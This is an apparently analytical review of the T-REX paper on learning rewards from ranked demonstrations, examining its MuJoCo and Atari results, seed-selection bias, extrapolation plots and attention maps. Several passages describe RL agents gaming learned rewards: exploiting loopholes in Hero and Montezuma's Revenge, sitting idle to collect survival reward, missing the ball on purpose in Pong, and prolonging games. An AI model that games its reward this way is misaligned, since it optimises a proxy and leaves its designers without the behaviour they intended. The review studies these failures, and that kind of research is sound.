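T-REX came close to PPO trained on the true reward in two stages, both on Hopper. In stage 1, the robot travelled less than a quarter of PPO's distance in the best of the nine demonstrations, but T-REX reached 95% of it. On HalfCheetah, T-REX improved with better demonstrations, from 24% of PPO's distance to 31% and then 72%. On Ant, it never exceeded 4%.

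The PPO figure is what one algorithm achieved, and another algorithm or a longer training run might go farther, although Brown and colleagues call it the best achievable performance. They don't say how long they trained PPO on either the learned or the true reward in these experiments. If the T-REX agents trained for much longer than 64,000 steps, they had an advantage over the demonstrator, which stopped at that point. But extra training only helps if the reward encourages the right behaviour, so the learned reward must still explain why the agent moved forward.

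### The same gait, only faster

HalfCheetah's movements help explain why the quality of the demonstrations mattered so much. The PPO agent that supplied the demonstrations first learned to crawl and later began trying to walk upright. Brown and colleagues compared images of the best demonstration from each stage with images of the T-REX policy trained on demonstrations from that stage.

At stage 1, the T-REX agent crawled much like the demonstrator, but faster. It travelled 46.90 units, slightly more than the 44.98 of the best stage 2 demonstration, which it hadn't been shown. At stage 2, the agent again kept the demonstrated gait, but moved faster and partly stabilised it. It learned a gait that Brown and colleagues describe as near-optimal only at stage 3, although it covered 72% of the distance that PPO reached with the true reward.

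The learner therefore outperformed the demonstrations mostly by improving a style of movement they already contained. This is a natural result of learning from rankings, because comparing runs that consist mostly of crawling can teach the network that faster crawling is better but provides little evidence about how an upright run should score. As with the robot that walked one, two and three metres, more than one reward fits the ranking. The network might have learned to reward forward speed in general, or it might have learned to reward the postures of the best crawlers, in which case standing up would lower the agent's reward.

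### Reading the extrapolation plots

To test the learned reward directly, Brown and colleagues took trajectories of widely varying quality and plotted each one's true return against its return under the learned reward. They published one plot for each robot, all using rewards learned from stage 1.

The important part of each plot is to the right of the best demonstration, where the network had no training examples. If the points keep rising there, an agent that improves at the task will keep earning more learned reward. If they level off, the agent has no incentive to improve further, and if they fall, it has an incentive to get worse. The height of the points means little, because Brown and colleagues rescaled the learned returns to match the range of the true ones.

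For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned and true returns had a strong positive correlation that continued well past the best demonstration. For Ant, the correlation was weaker. Brown and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, so this comparison is based on their plots. They connect a strong correlation with the ability to surpass the demonstrations. A blog post on the method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021), more cautiously treats a strong correlation as a sign that extrapolation is more likely.

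In HalfCheetah, the stage 1 reward correlated well with the true return, even on trajectories much better than the demonstrations. But the agent trained on this reward learned to crawl quickly and covered only 24% of the distance that PPO covered with the true reward.

There are two likely explanations. PPO may have settled on crawling because every small change to the gait lowered the reward, even though running would have earned more. In that case the reward was good and the optimisation failed. Or the learned reward may have scored a fast crawl as highly as a run. The plot might not show this, because its trajectories may not include the behaviour PPO finds when it maximises the learned reward.

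One could separate these explanations by computing the learned return of both the fast crawler and the agent that PPO trained on the true reward. If the true-reward agent scores higher, PPO failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour. If the crawler scores as high or higher, the learned reward is at fault. Brown and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### What went wrong with Ant?

At stage 1, T-REX's Ant agent travelled 4.93 units on average, about three times as far as the best demonstration (1.56). Both distances are very small compared with the 182.23 units PPO covered using the true reward. The T-REX results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.86, more than half the average.

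Stage 2 was a much fairer test, with 40 demonstrations that give 780 ranked pairs, compared with 66 at stage 1. The best demonstration travelled 54.64 units, or 30% of the distance PPO reached with the true reward. T-REX travelled 7.34 units, while BCO, which only tried to copy the best demonstration, travelled 26.56, more than three times as far.

Brown and colleagues attribute this failure to the weaker correlation between learned and true returns on Ant, and Brown repeats this explanation in his dissertation. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Ant plot shows the reward learned from the 12 stage 1 demonstrations, and the agent trained on that reward beat its best demonstration. The agent that failed was trained on a different reward, learned from the 40 stage 2 demonstrations, and they published no plot of that reward.

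Poor extrapolation also can't fully explain the result. The agent could have traveled more than 7.34 units without going beyond the range of the demonstrations, because at least one of them had gone more than seven times as far. If the stage 2 network had learned its training rankings properly, it would have assigned that demonstration a high return, and an agent that matched it would have earned a high return too.

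The ranking may have been part of the problem. The true return also penalises large forces, so a run could rank higher because the robot used less force, even if it moved no farther forward. If early Ant runs differed more in force than in distance, their ranking would have contained little information about moving forward. The reward network takes only states as input, so it could detect force only through its effects on the body's motion. Brown and colleagues didn't investigate this possibility.

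PPO could learn to move the Ant, since it covered 182.23 units with the true reward. It is unclear whether the stage 2 reward was higher for the wrong behaviour, or was higher for the right behaviour but gave PPO too little guidance towards it. Comparing the learned returns of the 54.64-unit demonstration and the final policy would help settle this. A higher return for the demonstration would mean that PPO had failed to find behaviour that the network correctly scored well, while a higher return for the final policy would mean that the network had scored an Ant that hardly moved above one that walked.

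## In which Atari games did the policy beat the best demonstration?

T-REX beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but scored zero in Hero. The margins varied much more than in the locomotion tests, from about 25% in Seaquest to a factor of 40 in Q\*bert. Each score is the best of three training runs, so it overstates the method's typical performance, but in most of the games this probably didn't change whether T-REX beat the best demonstration.

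### Demonstrations from a beginner

The eight games require different skills. In Pong and Breakout the player hits a ball with a paddle. Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders are shooting games, and Enduro is a car race. In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. In Hero the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies.

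Brown and colleagues again took the demonstrations from a PPO agent that was still learning. For most games, they saved a copy of the agent every 50 updates and used these copies to record 12 full games. For Seaquest, which PPO learns quickly, they saved a copy every 5 updates. For Enduro, they started at update 3,100 because the agent scored nothing until after update 3,000, and earlier demonstrations would all have tied at zero and been impossible to rank. Choosing when to save copies gave the researchers some control over how good the demonstrations were, and so over how hard the best one was to beat.

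The researchers trained the reward network on ranked demonstrations with the score and remaining lives hidden, then used PPO to train a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The researchers trained BCO on the same 12 recordings as T-REX. Training it on only the best few didn't help, probably because that left too little data. GAIL was very sensitive to poor demonstrations, so they gave it ten games played by the copy of the agent that had produced T-REX's best demonstration. They also tuned GAIL's settings on expert games of Breakout and Pong.

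### Scores in the eight games

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | T-REX / best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686.0 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 2.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 | 6.9 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | n/a |
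| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 40 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 1.7 |

T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four of the eight games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert. Ratios aren't meaningful for Pong because its score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. T-REX beat the best Pong demonstration by four points but still lost on average.

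Neither baseline beat the best demonstration in any game. BCO scored below even the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL exceeded the average only in Space Invaders. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) puts the score of uniformly random play at about 162 in Q\*bert and 156 in Space Invaders, so BCO did no better than random play in those two games. Brown and colleagues weren't surprised by GAIL's scores, since earlier work had found that similar methods do badly on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. T-REX's lead over these baselines is therefore weak evidence in its favour, and comparing it with the demonstrations is more useful.

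Extrapolation plots like those for the robots showed learned and true returns rising together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The two were less closely related in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, so two of the seven wins, including by far the largest, came from rewards that extrapolated poorly.

Unlike the locomotion results, the Atari results don't include a PPO agent trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues list scores for an agent that had both expert demonstrations and the true reward, which can serve as a substitute. T-REX reached 71% of that agent's score in Breakout, 65% in Beam Rider, 30% in Enduro and 6% in Seaquest, where the other agent averaged 12,400. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored about one and a half times as much as the other agent. The comparison is rough because the other agent used a different learning algorithm, but it suggests that T-REX learned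 very little of Seaquest even though it beat the best demonstration.

### The best of three runs

Each T-REX score in the table comes from the best of three training runs. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained a policy with each of three *seeds*, ran each policy 30 times, averaged its scores, and reported the highest of the three averages. A seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, which affects the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries.

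Reporting the best of three runs inflates the scores of unreliable methods most. If scores vary between runs according to a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose two methods both average 500 points, but one has a standard deviation of 20 between runs and the other 200. The reported scores would be about 517 and 669, even though the expected score from a single run is 500 for both.

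*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect outside reinforcement learning. On each of 1,965 datasets, it compared the best result from several seeds with the mean result. The two were the same for logistic regression, because it produces the same model whatever the seed. For random forests, whose training is partly random, the difference grew with the number of seeds.

Reinforcement learning runs can vary so much that even averaging them gives misleading results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten HalfCheetah runs of one algorithm with identical settings were split into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). For Atari, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing scores from five runs per game produced a false improvement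 more than half the time. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. Taking the highest score adds bias to this noise, and *Let's Play Again* (2019), which examined Atari agents, warns that the top-scoring model is likely to be an outlier.

A practical objection is that the researchers picked the best run by its game score, which T-REX is supposed to do without. On a task with no score, a user could choose the run with the highest learned reward or judge by watching the agents, but either method could lead to a different choice.

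The comparison also favors the demonstrations in one way. The best demonstration score is a maximum too, the highest from 12 single games, while each T-REX score is an average over 30 games. One lucky game can raise the best demonstration score considerably but has little effect on T-REX's average.

T-REX would still have beaten the best demonstration in Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert if the rule had been to report the average of the three runs. Scores can't fall below zero in any of the games except Pong, so even if both unreported runs scored zero, the average would be a third of the best run. That minimum is 74 in Breakout, 196 in Enduro and 10,782 in Q\*bert, each higher than the best demonstration.

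Whether the other four wins hold for the three-run average depends on the two unreported runs. For that average to match the best demonstration in Beam Rider, those runs needed only 330 points each, about half the average demonstration's score. In Space Invaders they needed 384, slightly more than the average demonstration. They needed −8 in Pong and 526 in Seaquest, both well above the average demonstration. The Beam Rider win therefore probably holds, and the Seaquest and Pong wins are the least certain.

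Chance variation between games is a smaller concern. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* used the same best-of-three rule for D-REX but also reported standard deviations, apparently across the best policy's 20 games. In Space Invaders, the D-REX agent averaged 1,122.5 points with a standard deviation of 501.2. If the T-REX agent's scores varied as much, the standard error of its 30-game average would be about 92 points, much less than its 432-point lead over the best demonstration.

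### Novice human players

A half-trained PPO agent may play badly in different ways from a person, so Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on human demonstrations. These came from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, which Kurin and colleagues collected from website visitors playing in their browsers. It holds 2,367 games, or about 45 hours of play, across five titles, from players of widely varying skill.

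For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues removed playthroughs with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by true score and selected 12 as demonstrations. They kept the same training settings and again reported the best of three runs. The last two columns below come from Kurin and colleagues.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | Best game in full dataset | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
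| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 | 27,900 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 | 29,311 | 211 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 | 41,425 | 162 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 | 3,355 | 156 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 | 67,150 | 30,368 |

T-REX scored 7.9 times as high as the best demonstration in Q\*bert, 4.8 times as high in Video Pinball and 2.3 times as high in Space Invaders. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Ms Pacman it scored below even the average demonstration. Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman are both maze games, as is Hero.

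Brown and colleagues call the demonstrators novices. They don't explain how they chose the 12 games, but the scores are low for this dataset. The best Q\*bert demonstration scored about 2% of the best player's score, and the best Space Invaders demonstration about 14%. T-REX's wins were over these weak games, and none of its scores came near the best human score for the same title.

The Video Pinball win means very little. Random play scored 30,368, seven times as much as the best demonstration and one and a half times as much as T-REX. The random and T-REX scores may not be strictly comparable, because Kurin and colleagues let their agents choose a new action on every frame and the T-REX agent may have had to hold each action for longer. Even so, an agent can evidently score 20,000 in this game without learning anything about what the 12 players were trying to do. The other two wins can't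 be explained this way, because T-REX scored about 42 times as much as random play in Q\*bert and seven times as much in Space Invaders.

Kurin and colleagues had trained an imitation agent on their own data and found that it generally did better when they kept only the higher-scoring games. With just the top 5% of games, it scored 545 in Q\*bert, 144 in Space Invaders and 418 in Ms Pacman. T-REX exceeded all three scores from a dozen poor games, even though the imitation agent's training also used the points scored in the recordings. But the imitation agent learned only from recordings, while T-REX's agent practised for 50 million frames. Some of the difference must come from practice, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the ranking helped.

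### A rival with expert demonstrations

The most informative comparison is with the agents that Ibarz and colleagues had published a year earlier, because those agents also learned Atari games without direct access to the score. Their method, which Brown and colleagues abbreviate to DQfD+A, combines demonstrations with preferences that it collects during training. An expert game tester had supplied the demonstrations. The two methods have seven games in common:

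| Game | DQfD+A best demonstration | DQfD+A score | T-REX best demonstration | T-REX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 1,188 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 33 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 600 | 747.3 |

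The best demonstration's score in this table differs slightly from the main results in two games. It is 1,188 instead of 1,332 in Beam Rider, and 33 instead of 32 in Breakout. Brown and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Using this table's figures, T-REX's score would be 2.8 times the best demonstration's instead of 2.5 times in Beam Rider, and 6.7 times instead of 6.9 times in Breakout, so T-REX beats the best demonstration in both games with either set of figures.

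T-REX beat its own best demonstration in six of the seven games, and DQfD+A beat its own in three. Ibarz and colleagues claim only Pong and Enduro. The third is Breakout, where DQfD+A scored 85 against the demonstration's 79 and they describe the results as especially noisy. But DQfD+A outscored T-REX in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, although Brown and colleagues mention only the last two in their text.

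The two counts differ because each method was judged against different demonstrations. In Beam Rider, DQfD+A scored 4,100, well below its expert's 19,844, while T-REX scored less than DQfD+A but still beat its own best demonstration, which scored only a little over 1,000. Brown and colleagues say the two sets of demonstrations differ in quality by a factor of 38 on average, but the factor ranges from 2.4 in Breakout to 169 in Seaquest.

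The DQfD+A agents would have beaten T-REX's demonstrations in six of the seven games, as many as T-REX did, but T-REX would have beaten the expert demonstrations used to train DQfD+A only in Breakout. This doesn't predict how either method would perform if it trained on the other's demonstrations, and T-REX might well do better with expert games to learn from. Beating the demonstrator shows improvement over a particular set of examples, so it can't be used to rank two methods that started from different ones.

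A policy trained on the true reward can still fail to beat a strong demonstrator. The original DQfD algorithm trains on both the game's actual score and demonstrations, but by Brown and colleagues' count, it beat its best demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games.

T-REX's clearest advantage is that it needs little human feedback. Its 12 demonstrations yield at most 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues say DQfD+A used 3,400 labels, but the scores they quote match those that Ibarz and colleagues report for their full schedule of 6,800 labels. That schedule was supplemented by about 1,000 labels from a program that preferred the expert's play to the agent's early attempts. The gap in feedback is therefore about twice as large as Brown and colleagues claimed. However, a T-REX comparison covers two whole games, while a DQfD+A label covers two clips of 1.7 seconds each. Ibarz and colleagues assume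 that a person can label 750 pairs of clips an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours. Both sets of experiments used the game's score, rather than people, to generate the preferences.

The experiments also differ in ways that favor each method. T-REX's scores are the best of three runs, while DQfD+A's are averages of three. If T-REX's scores were averaged too, it would still lead in Breakout if its other two runs had scored 17 points each, but they would have needed about 4,800 each in Q\*bert and about 380 each in Seaquest. However, DQfD+A trained for 200 million frames (50 million agent steps of four frames each), four times the number stated for T-REX.

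Comparing scores in the seven games also doesn't isolate the quality of the learned reward, because the two methods used different learning algorithms. T-REX used PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and DQfD+A used a variant of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The choice of algorithm can affect scores a lot. Ibarz and colleagues compared their own agents, trained from preferences without demonstrations, with those of Christiano and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and somewhat fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues' agents scored 10,000 in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro, while Ibarz and colleagues' scored 3,000 and 1,600. Christiano and colleagues' agents also outscored T-REX in Beam Rider, Pong and Seaquest, using no demonstrations but 5,500 labels collected during training.

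## Which games defeated the method, and why?

T-REX failed in three maze games, scoring nothing in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge and less than the average demonstration in Ms Pacman. In Pong it beat the best demonstration but still lost on average. All the Pong demonstrations were losses, and the better losses were also longer, which probably led the learned reward to favour long games over winning ones. The maze failures are harder to explain. The learned reward is the more likely cause in Hero, while the agent might have failed in Montezuma's Revenge even with a good reward.

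### Learned returns against game scores

Brown and colleagues checked each Atari reward with an extrapolation plot, as they had for the robots, comparing the learned return of complete games with the true score. In five games, the two rose together beyond the best demonstration, and T-REX won in all five. The relationship was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, but that didn't always mean failure. Results in these three games ranged from zero in Hero to the method's largest win in Q\*bert, where PPO had found a repeatable way to score that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

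The plots may also make the learned rewards look better than they are. If the average frame has a positive learned reward, a longer game gets a higher learned return even when its frames are no better. Good players usually survive longer in games like Space Invaders, so the plotted returns could rise partly because the games are longer. Dividing each return by the number of frames would help separate the effect of length from that of frame quality, but Brown and colleagues don't report this check.

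### What attention maps reveal

An attention map estimates which parts of the screen affect the learned reward. Brown and colleagues covered a 3×3-pixel patch of one frame with the game's background colour, ran the altered observation through the network, and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They then moved the patch by one pixel and repeated the measurement. The value of the map at pixel *p* is

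A(p) = Σ | r̂(s) − r̂(s with patch *m* covered) |,

where the sum runs over every patch *m* that contains *p*. A patch fits into an 84×84 frame in 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions, so mapping all four frames of one observation takes about 27,000 passes through the network. For each game, they mapped the observations with the highest and lowest learned reward among the trajectories in the extrapolation plot.

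The Breakout maps make sense. The highest-scoring observation had many bricks missing and the ball on its way to another, while the lowest-scoring one had an untouched wall. Covering bricks changed the reward most, and covering the ball or paddle changed it less. The network seems to have learned to measure progress by the state of the wall.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, got a different map for the same game. They trained a network to predict the points scored at each step, and its output depended mostly on the ball's position. This is to be expected, because predicting when a brick will break requires knowing where the ball is, while ranking two stretches of play requires only some sign of which player has got further.

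Space Invaders provides better evidence of extrapolation. The observation with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. However, the map for this observation highlighted the protective barriers, not the player's ship. The network may have learned to assign reward to intact barriers, or the map may have highlighted them because little else was left on the screen to cover.

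In Hero, the observation with the lowest reward showed a bomb killing the player's character instead of destroying a wall. Covering the character, the explosion or the wall changed the reward. Brown and colleagues found the highest-reward observation difficult to interpret, but the network responded to the character and the shape of the maze around it. They conclude from the full set of maps showing these effects that their networks were learning relevant features. If so, learning relevant features isn't enough for the agent to play well, since it scored zero in Hero even though the maps look nearly as sensible as those for Breakout.

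The formula uses absolute values, so the map doesn't show whether a highlighted object raises or lowers the reward. People also tend to read too much into such maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied maps of game-playing policies and found 46 published claims that relied on them, only three of which had further experimental support. They also tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The gap was prominent in their original map, but when they moved the bricks sideways, its prominence changed with its location. A network that had learned the general idea of a gap should have responded to it in either place.

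Michaud and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and constructing inputs to test them. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block on a small grid, and the map suggested that the network's reward depended only on whether a goal block was visible. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network output a reward close to 1, as if the agent had reached it.

This diagnosis was correct, but it didn't predict how agents would behave. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal block, the faulty network's outputs changed a lot, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A policy depends on how rewards compare across states, whereas an attention map gives every change in output equal weight. The Hero maps therefore can't show whether the learned reward favoured good play.

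### Was the reward or the search at fault in Hero?

Brown and colleagues attribute the failure on Hero to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. They group it with Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman as games that require both navigating mazes and balancing objectives.

A method that learns from rankings has difficulty balancing objectives. Suppose rescuing a person is worth 1,000 points and destroying an enemy 50, and the better demonstrations contain more of both. A reward function that counts only destroyed enemies would still rank the demonstrations correctly. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a network trained on comparisons can learn the sizes of rewards only from pairs that happen to link large and small rewards through intermediate ones.

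But an agent that gave the objectives the wrong weights should still score some points, and T-REX's reported score on Hero is zero. That score is the best of three training runs, and scores can't be negative, so all three agents must have scored zero in each of their 30 test games. BCO averaged 2,167 points after copying the same demonstrations. Seaquest also has competing objectives, including shooting enemies, collecting divers and returning to the surface, and T-REX narrowly beat the best demonstration there.

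The alternative explanation is poor *exploration*, meaning that PPO never tried the actions that would have earned a high learned reward. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PPO can evidently find points in Hero when it is rewarded for scoring them. A PPO agent trained on the true score produced the Hero demonstrations, the best of which scored 13,235 points, and it did so early in training. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* equates 50 PPO updates on Atari with 51,200 steps. At that rate, the 12 saved copies of the agent that produced the demonstrations span about 614,000 steps, or 2.5 million frames if each step covers four frames. The T-REX agents trained for 50 million frames, about 20 times as long.

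Ibarz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that learned rewards can go wrong in this game. Their Hero reward matched the true score well over sequences of 1,000 steps. They froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes that greatly increased the learned return while the game score collapsed. Such exploits didn't persist when people or a program kept labelling the agent's behaviour during training, because the new labels marked them as bad.

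T-REX always trains on a frozen reward, and it learns that reward from about a hundredth as many comparisons, so its Hero reward probably has at least as many loopholes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, makes this criticism more generally, arguing that an agent that optimises a fixed reward may reach states that the demonstrations don't contain, where the reward is unreliable.

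One possible loophole is to do nothing. The D-REX paper reports that its learned reward often paid the agent a little for staying alive, and PPO sometimes sat at the start screen to collect this reward indefinitely. Adding recordings of an idle player, ranked last, fixed the problem. D-REX uses the same loss as T-REX and the same sigmoid, which makes every reward positive, so a T-REX agent playing Hero could also have sat idle. But the T-REX paper doesn't describe what its Hero agents did, and the D-REX experiments left Hero out.

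A simple experiment would show whether the reward was bad or the search failed. The researchers could continue training the partly trained agent behind the 13,235-point demonstration on the learned reward, recording both its game score and its learned return. If the score fell while the learned return rose, the reward would be at fault. If the score held steady or improved, the reward would be adequate, and the original agents must have failed to find the behaviour it rewarded.

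Comparing the learned returns of the best demonstration and the failed policy, as suggested earlier for Ant, would take even less compute. It might also show that both explanations are partly right. The demonstration could have a higher learned return than the failed policy, which would mean PPO had missed something better, but further training from the demonstrator's level could still lower the score. The comparison should use the rewards after the sigmoid, because PPO maximised those.

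### Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman

Montezuma's Revenge is hard even with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues chose it, along with Hero and Private Eye, because agents have great trouble exploring it without demonstrations. Their agents that learned only from preferences made no progress. An agent with both the true score and expert demonstrations averaged 4,640 points, 14% of the expert's average of 33,220. In Hero, also a maze game, the same combination reached 106,000, more than the expert's best game.

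T-REX also makes exploration harder than necessary, because it uses the demonstrations only to train the reward network. The agent starts from scratch and has to rediscover any route the human players took. T-REX scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, as random play does, so the agent may never have come near a reward.

The learned reward was probably poor as well. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most snippets of 50 to 100 observations contain none. T-REX always labels one snippet in a pair as better, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' labelling system could mark two such clips as equally good. This could matter a lot, since Ibarz and colleagues found that labelling errors of 5% to 10% did significant damage in this game but had little effect in most others.

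Starting the agent at various points along a human player's route would make the next reward easier to reach. If the agent then learned to score, exploration had been the main obstacle, but if it still wandered off, the learned reward would more likely be the problem.

Exploration is a much weaker explanation for Ms Pacman, because even random play scores a few hundred points. The screen also shows the player's progress, since the dots disappear as the player eats them, much like the bricks in Breakout. T-REX did well on Breakout, so one might have expected it to do well on Ms Pacman too.

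The difference may lie in how survival relates to scoring. In Breakout, a player who keeps the ball in play will usually break more bricks. In Ms Pacman, the remaining dots may be near enemies, so the safest move is often not the one that scores the most points. A reward network that assigns a high reward to a half-empty maze rewards the agent for every frame it spends there, even if it eats no more dots. This explanation is speculative, though it would fit Brown and colleagues' point about balancing objectives. They published no extrapolation plots or attention maps for the two maze games with human demonstrations, and they didn't report how PPO performed on either game with the true score.

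### Why did the Pong agent prolong its games?

Brown and colleagues say that the Pong reward overfitted to the poor demonstrations and gave higher values to longer games without a significant win or loss. The scoring rules help explain why. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so in a game won or lost by *k* points, the loser has scored 21 − *k* and the two sides have played 42 − *k* points in total.

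| Final margin | Points played |
|---|---|
| −21 | 21 |
| −16 (close to the average demonstration) | 26 |
| −6 (best demonstration) | 36 |
| −1 or +1 | 41 |
| +6 | 36 |
| +21 | 21 |

In Pong, closer losses take more points to play. The demonstrations contained only losses, so game length was a good guide to their ranking. Among wins, the relationship reverses: better results take fewer points, and a 21–0 win takes as few as a 0–21 loss. A reward that favours long games would therefore extrapolate correctly from a score of −6 to about zero, but beyond that it would favour narrow wins over larger ones.

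This explains how the agent could beat the best demonstration without learning to win. Its average margin of −2.0 is close to the margin at which games last longest, though an average near zero could also come from a mix of clear wins and clear losses.

The network compared snippets of equal length with the score hidden, so it didn't learn about length directly. More likely, it learned to favour frames that are common in closer games. For example, if a better player returns the ball more often, the ball spends more of each snippet in play rather than out of reach behind the player's paddle. With a positive reward for every frame, PPO could then increase its return by keeping rallies going, whether or not it won them.

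Results from D-REX give this some support. Pong was the only one of its nine tasks in which D-REX failed to beat the best demonstration. It lost by an average of 9.5 points, while an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step lost by an average of 5.3. But the D-REX demonstrations had an average margin of +3.7 and included a win by 14 points, so a lack of winning examples can't be the only reason these learned rewards do badly in Pong.

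Human feedback can produce a similar mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judge prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. Under the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

The attention map for Pong can't confirm the preference for long rallies. It shows that the learned reward depended mainly on the ball and partly on the paddles, but so would a reward for either winning points or keeping the ball in play. Editing the screen to move the ball would be a better test. A network that rewards winning points should give a higher reward when the ball has passed the opponent's paddle than when it is in the middle of the court. If the middle of the court scored higher, the network would be rewarding rallies over points.

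## Could the wins have a simpler explanation?

Learning to stay alive could explain some of T-REX's wins. An agent that learned without demonstrations, from a reward of one point for each step it survived, scored about four times as much as the best demonstration given to T-REX in Beam Rider, 21 times as much in Q\*bert and twice as much in Breakout. The same agent scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, so T-REX's wins there must have come from something else. Three other shortcuts are possible: a loophole in Q\*bert, clues left on the screen, and the hand-written part of the locomotion reward.

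### A reward for staying alive

Brown and colleagues passed the Atari rewards through a sigmoid, so even a network that had learned nothing and output zero for every screen would give the agent a reward of 0.5 per step. PPO would then train the agent to survive, and in many Atari games players who survive longer also score more.

Suppose an agent in a shooting game can either attack or hide. If it attacks, the network's raw output is 0.5 per step, but the agent dies after 50 steps. If it hides, the raw output is −0.5 per step, and the agent lasts 200 steps. The raw totals are 25 and −100, so attacking is much better. After the sigmoid, the rewards are 0.62 and 0.38 per step and the totals are 31 and 76, so hiding is better. Discounting with γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, but hiding is still better, with totals of 25 for attacking and 33 for hiding.

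The strength of this incentive depends on when an episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives. If the episode continues after a lost life, an agent earning a steady 0.5 per step loses very little by dying, because the rewards keep coming. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent loses all later rewards, which are worth up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

Brown and colleagues say that they used the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs, but they don't say whether training episodes ended at each lost life. Ending them there was common practice. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, did so in Atari experiments that used another algorithm from the same collection. *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation for a similar collection called Stable-Baselines3, explains that the learner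 treats a lost life as the end of an episode, but the game restarts only when all lives are lost. The T-REX agents probably trained under this rule, though that is an inference from the defaults.

If training episodes ended whenever an agent lost a life, the agents received information that the demonstrations hadn't supplied. Brown and colleagues hid the number of remaining lives from the reward network, but each lost life would still have cut off PPO's rewards. That would have taught the agents to avoid dying, which is a large part of playing a shooting game well.

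### What does one point per step achieve?

The obvious test is to replace the learned reward with a constant and see how well the agent plays. The T-REX paper doesn't include this test, but *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, by three of the same four researchers, does. They worried that the sigmoid alone might explain the results of D-REX, which applies the T-REX loss to rankings it produces by adding noise to a policy trained by imitation. They trained a PPO agent with a reward of 1 at every step and otherwise kept the D-REX setup, including reporting the best of three runs.

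The table puts their results next to the original T-REX scores.

| Game | D-REX best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step | T-REX best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.85 | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | 84 | 586.8 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 | 800 | 32,345.8 |
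| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 600 | 747.3 |
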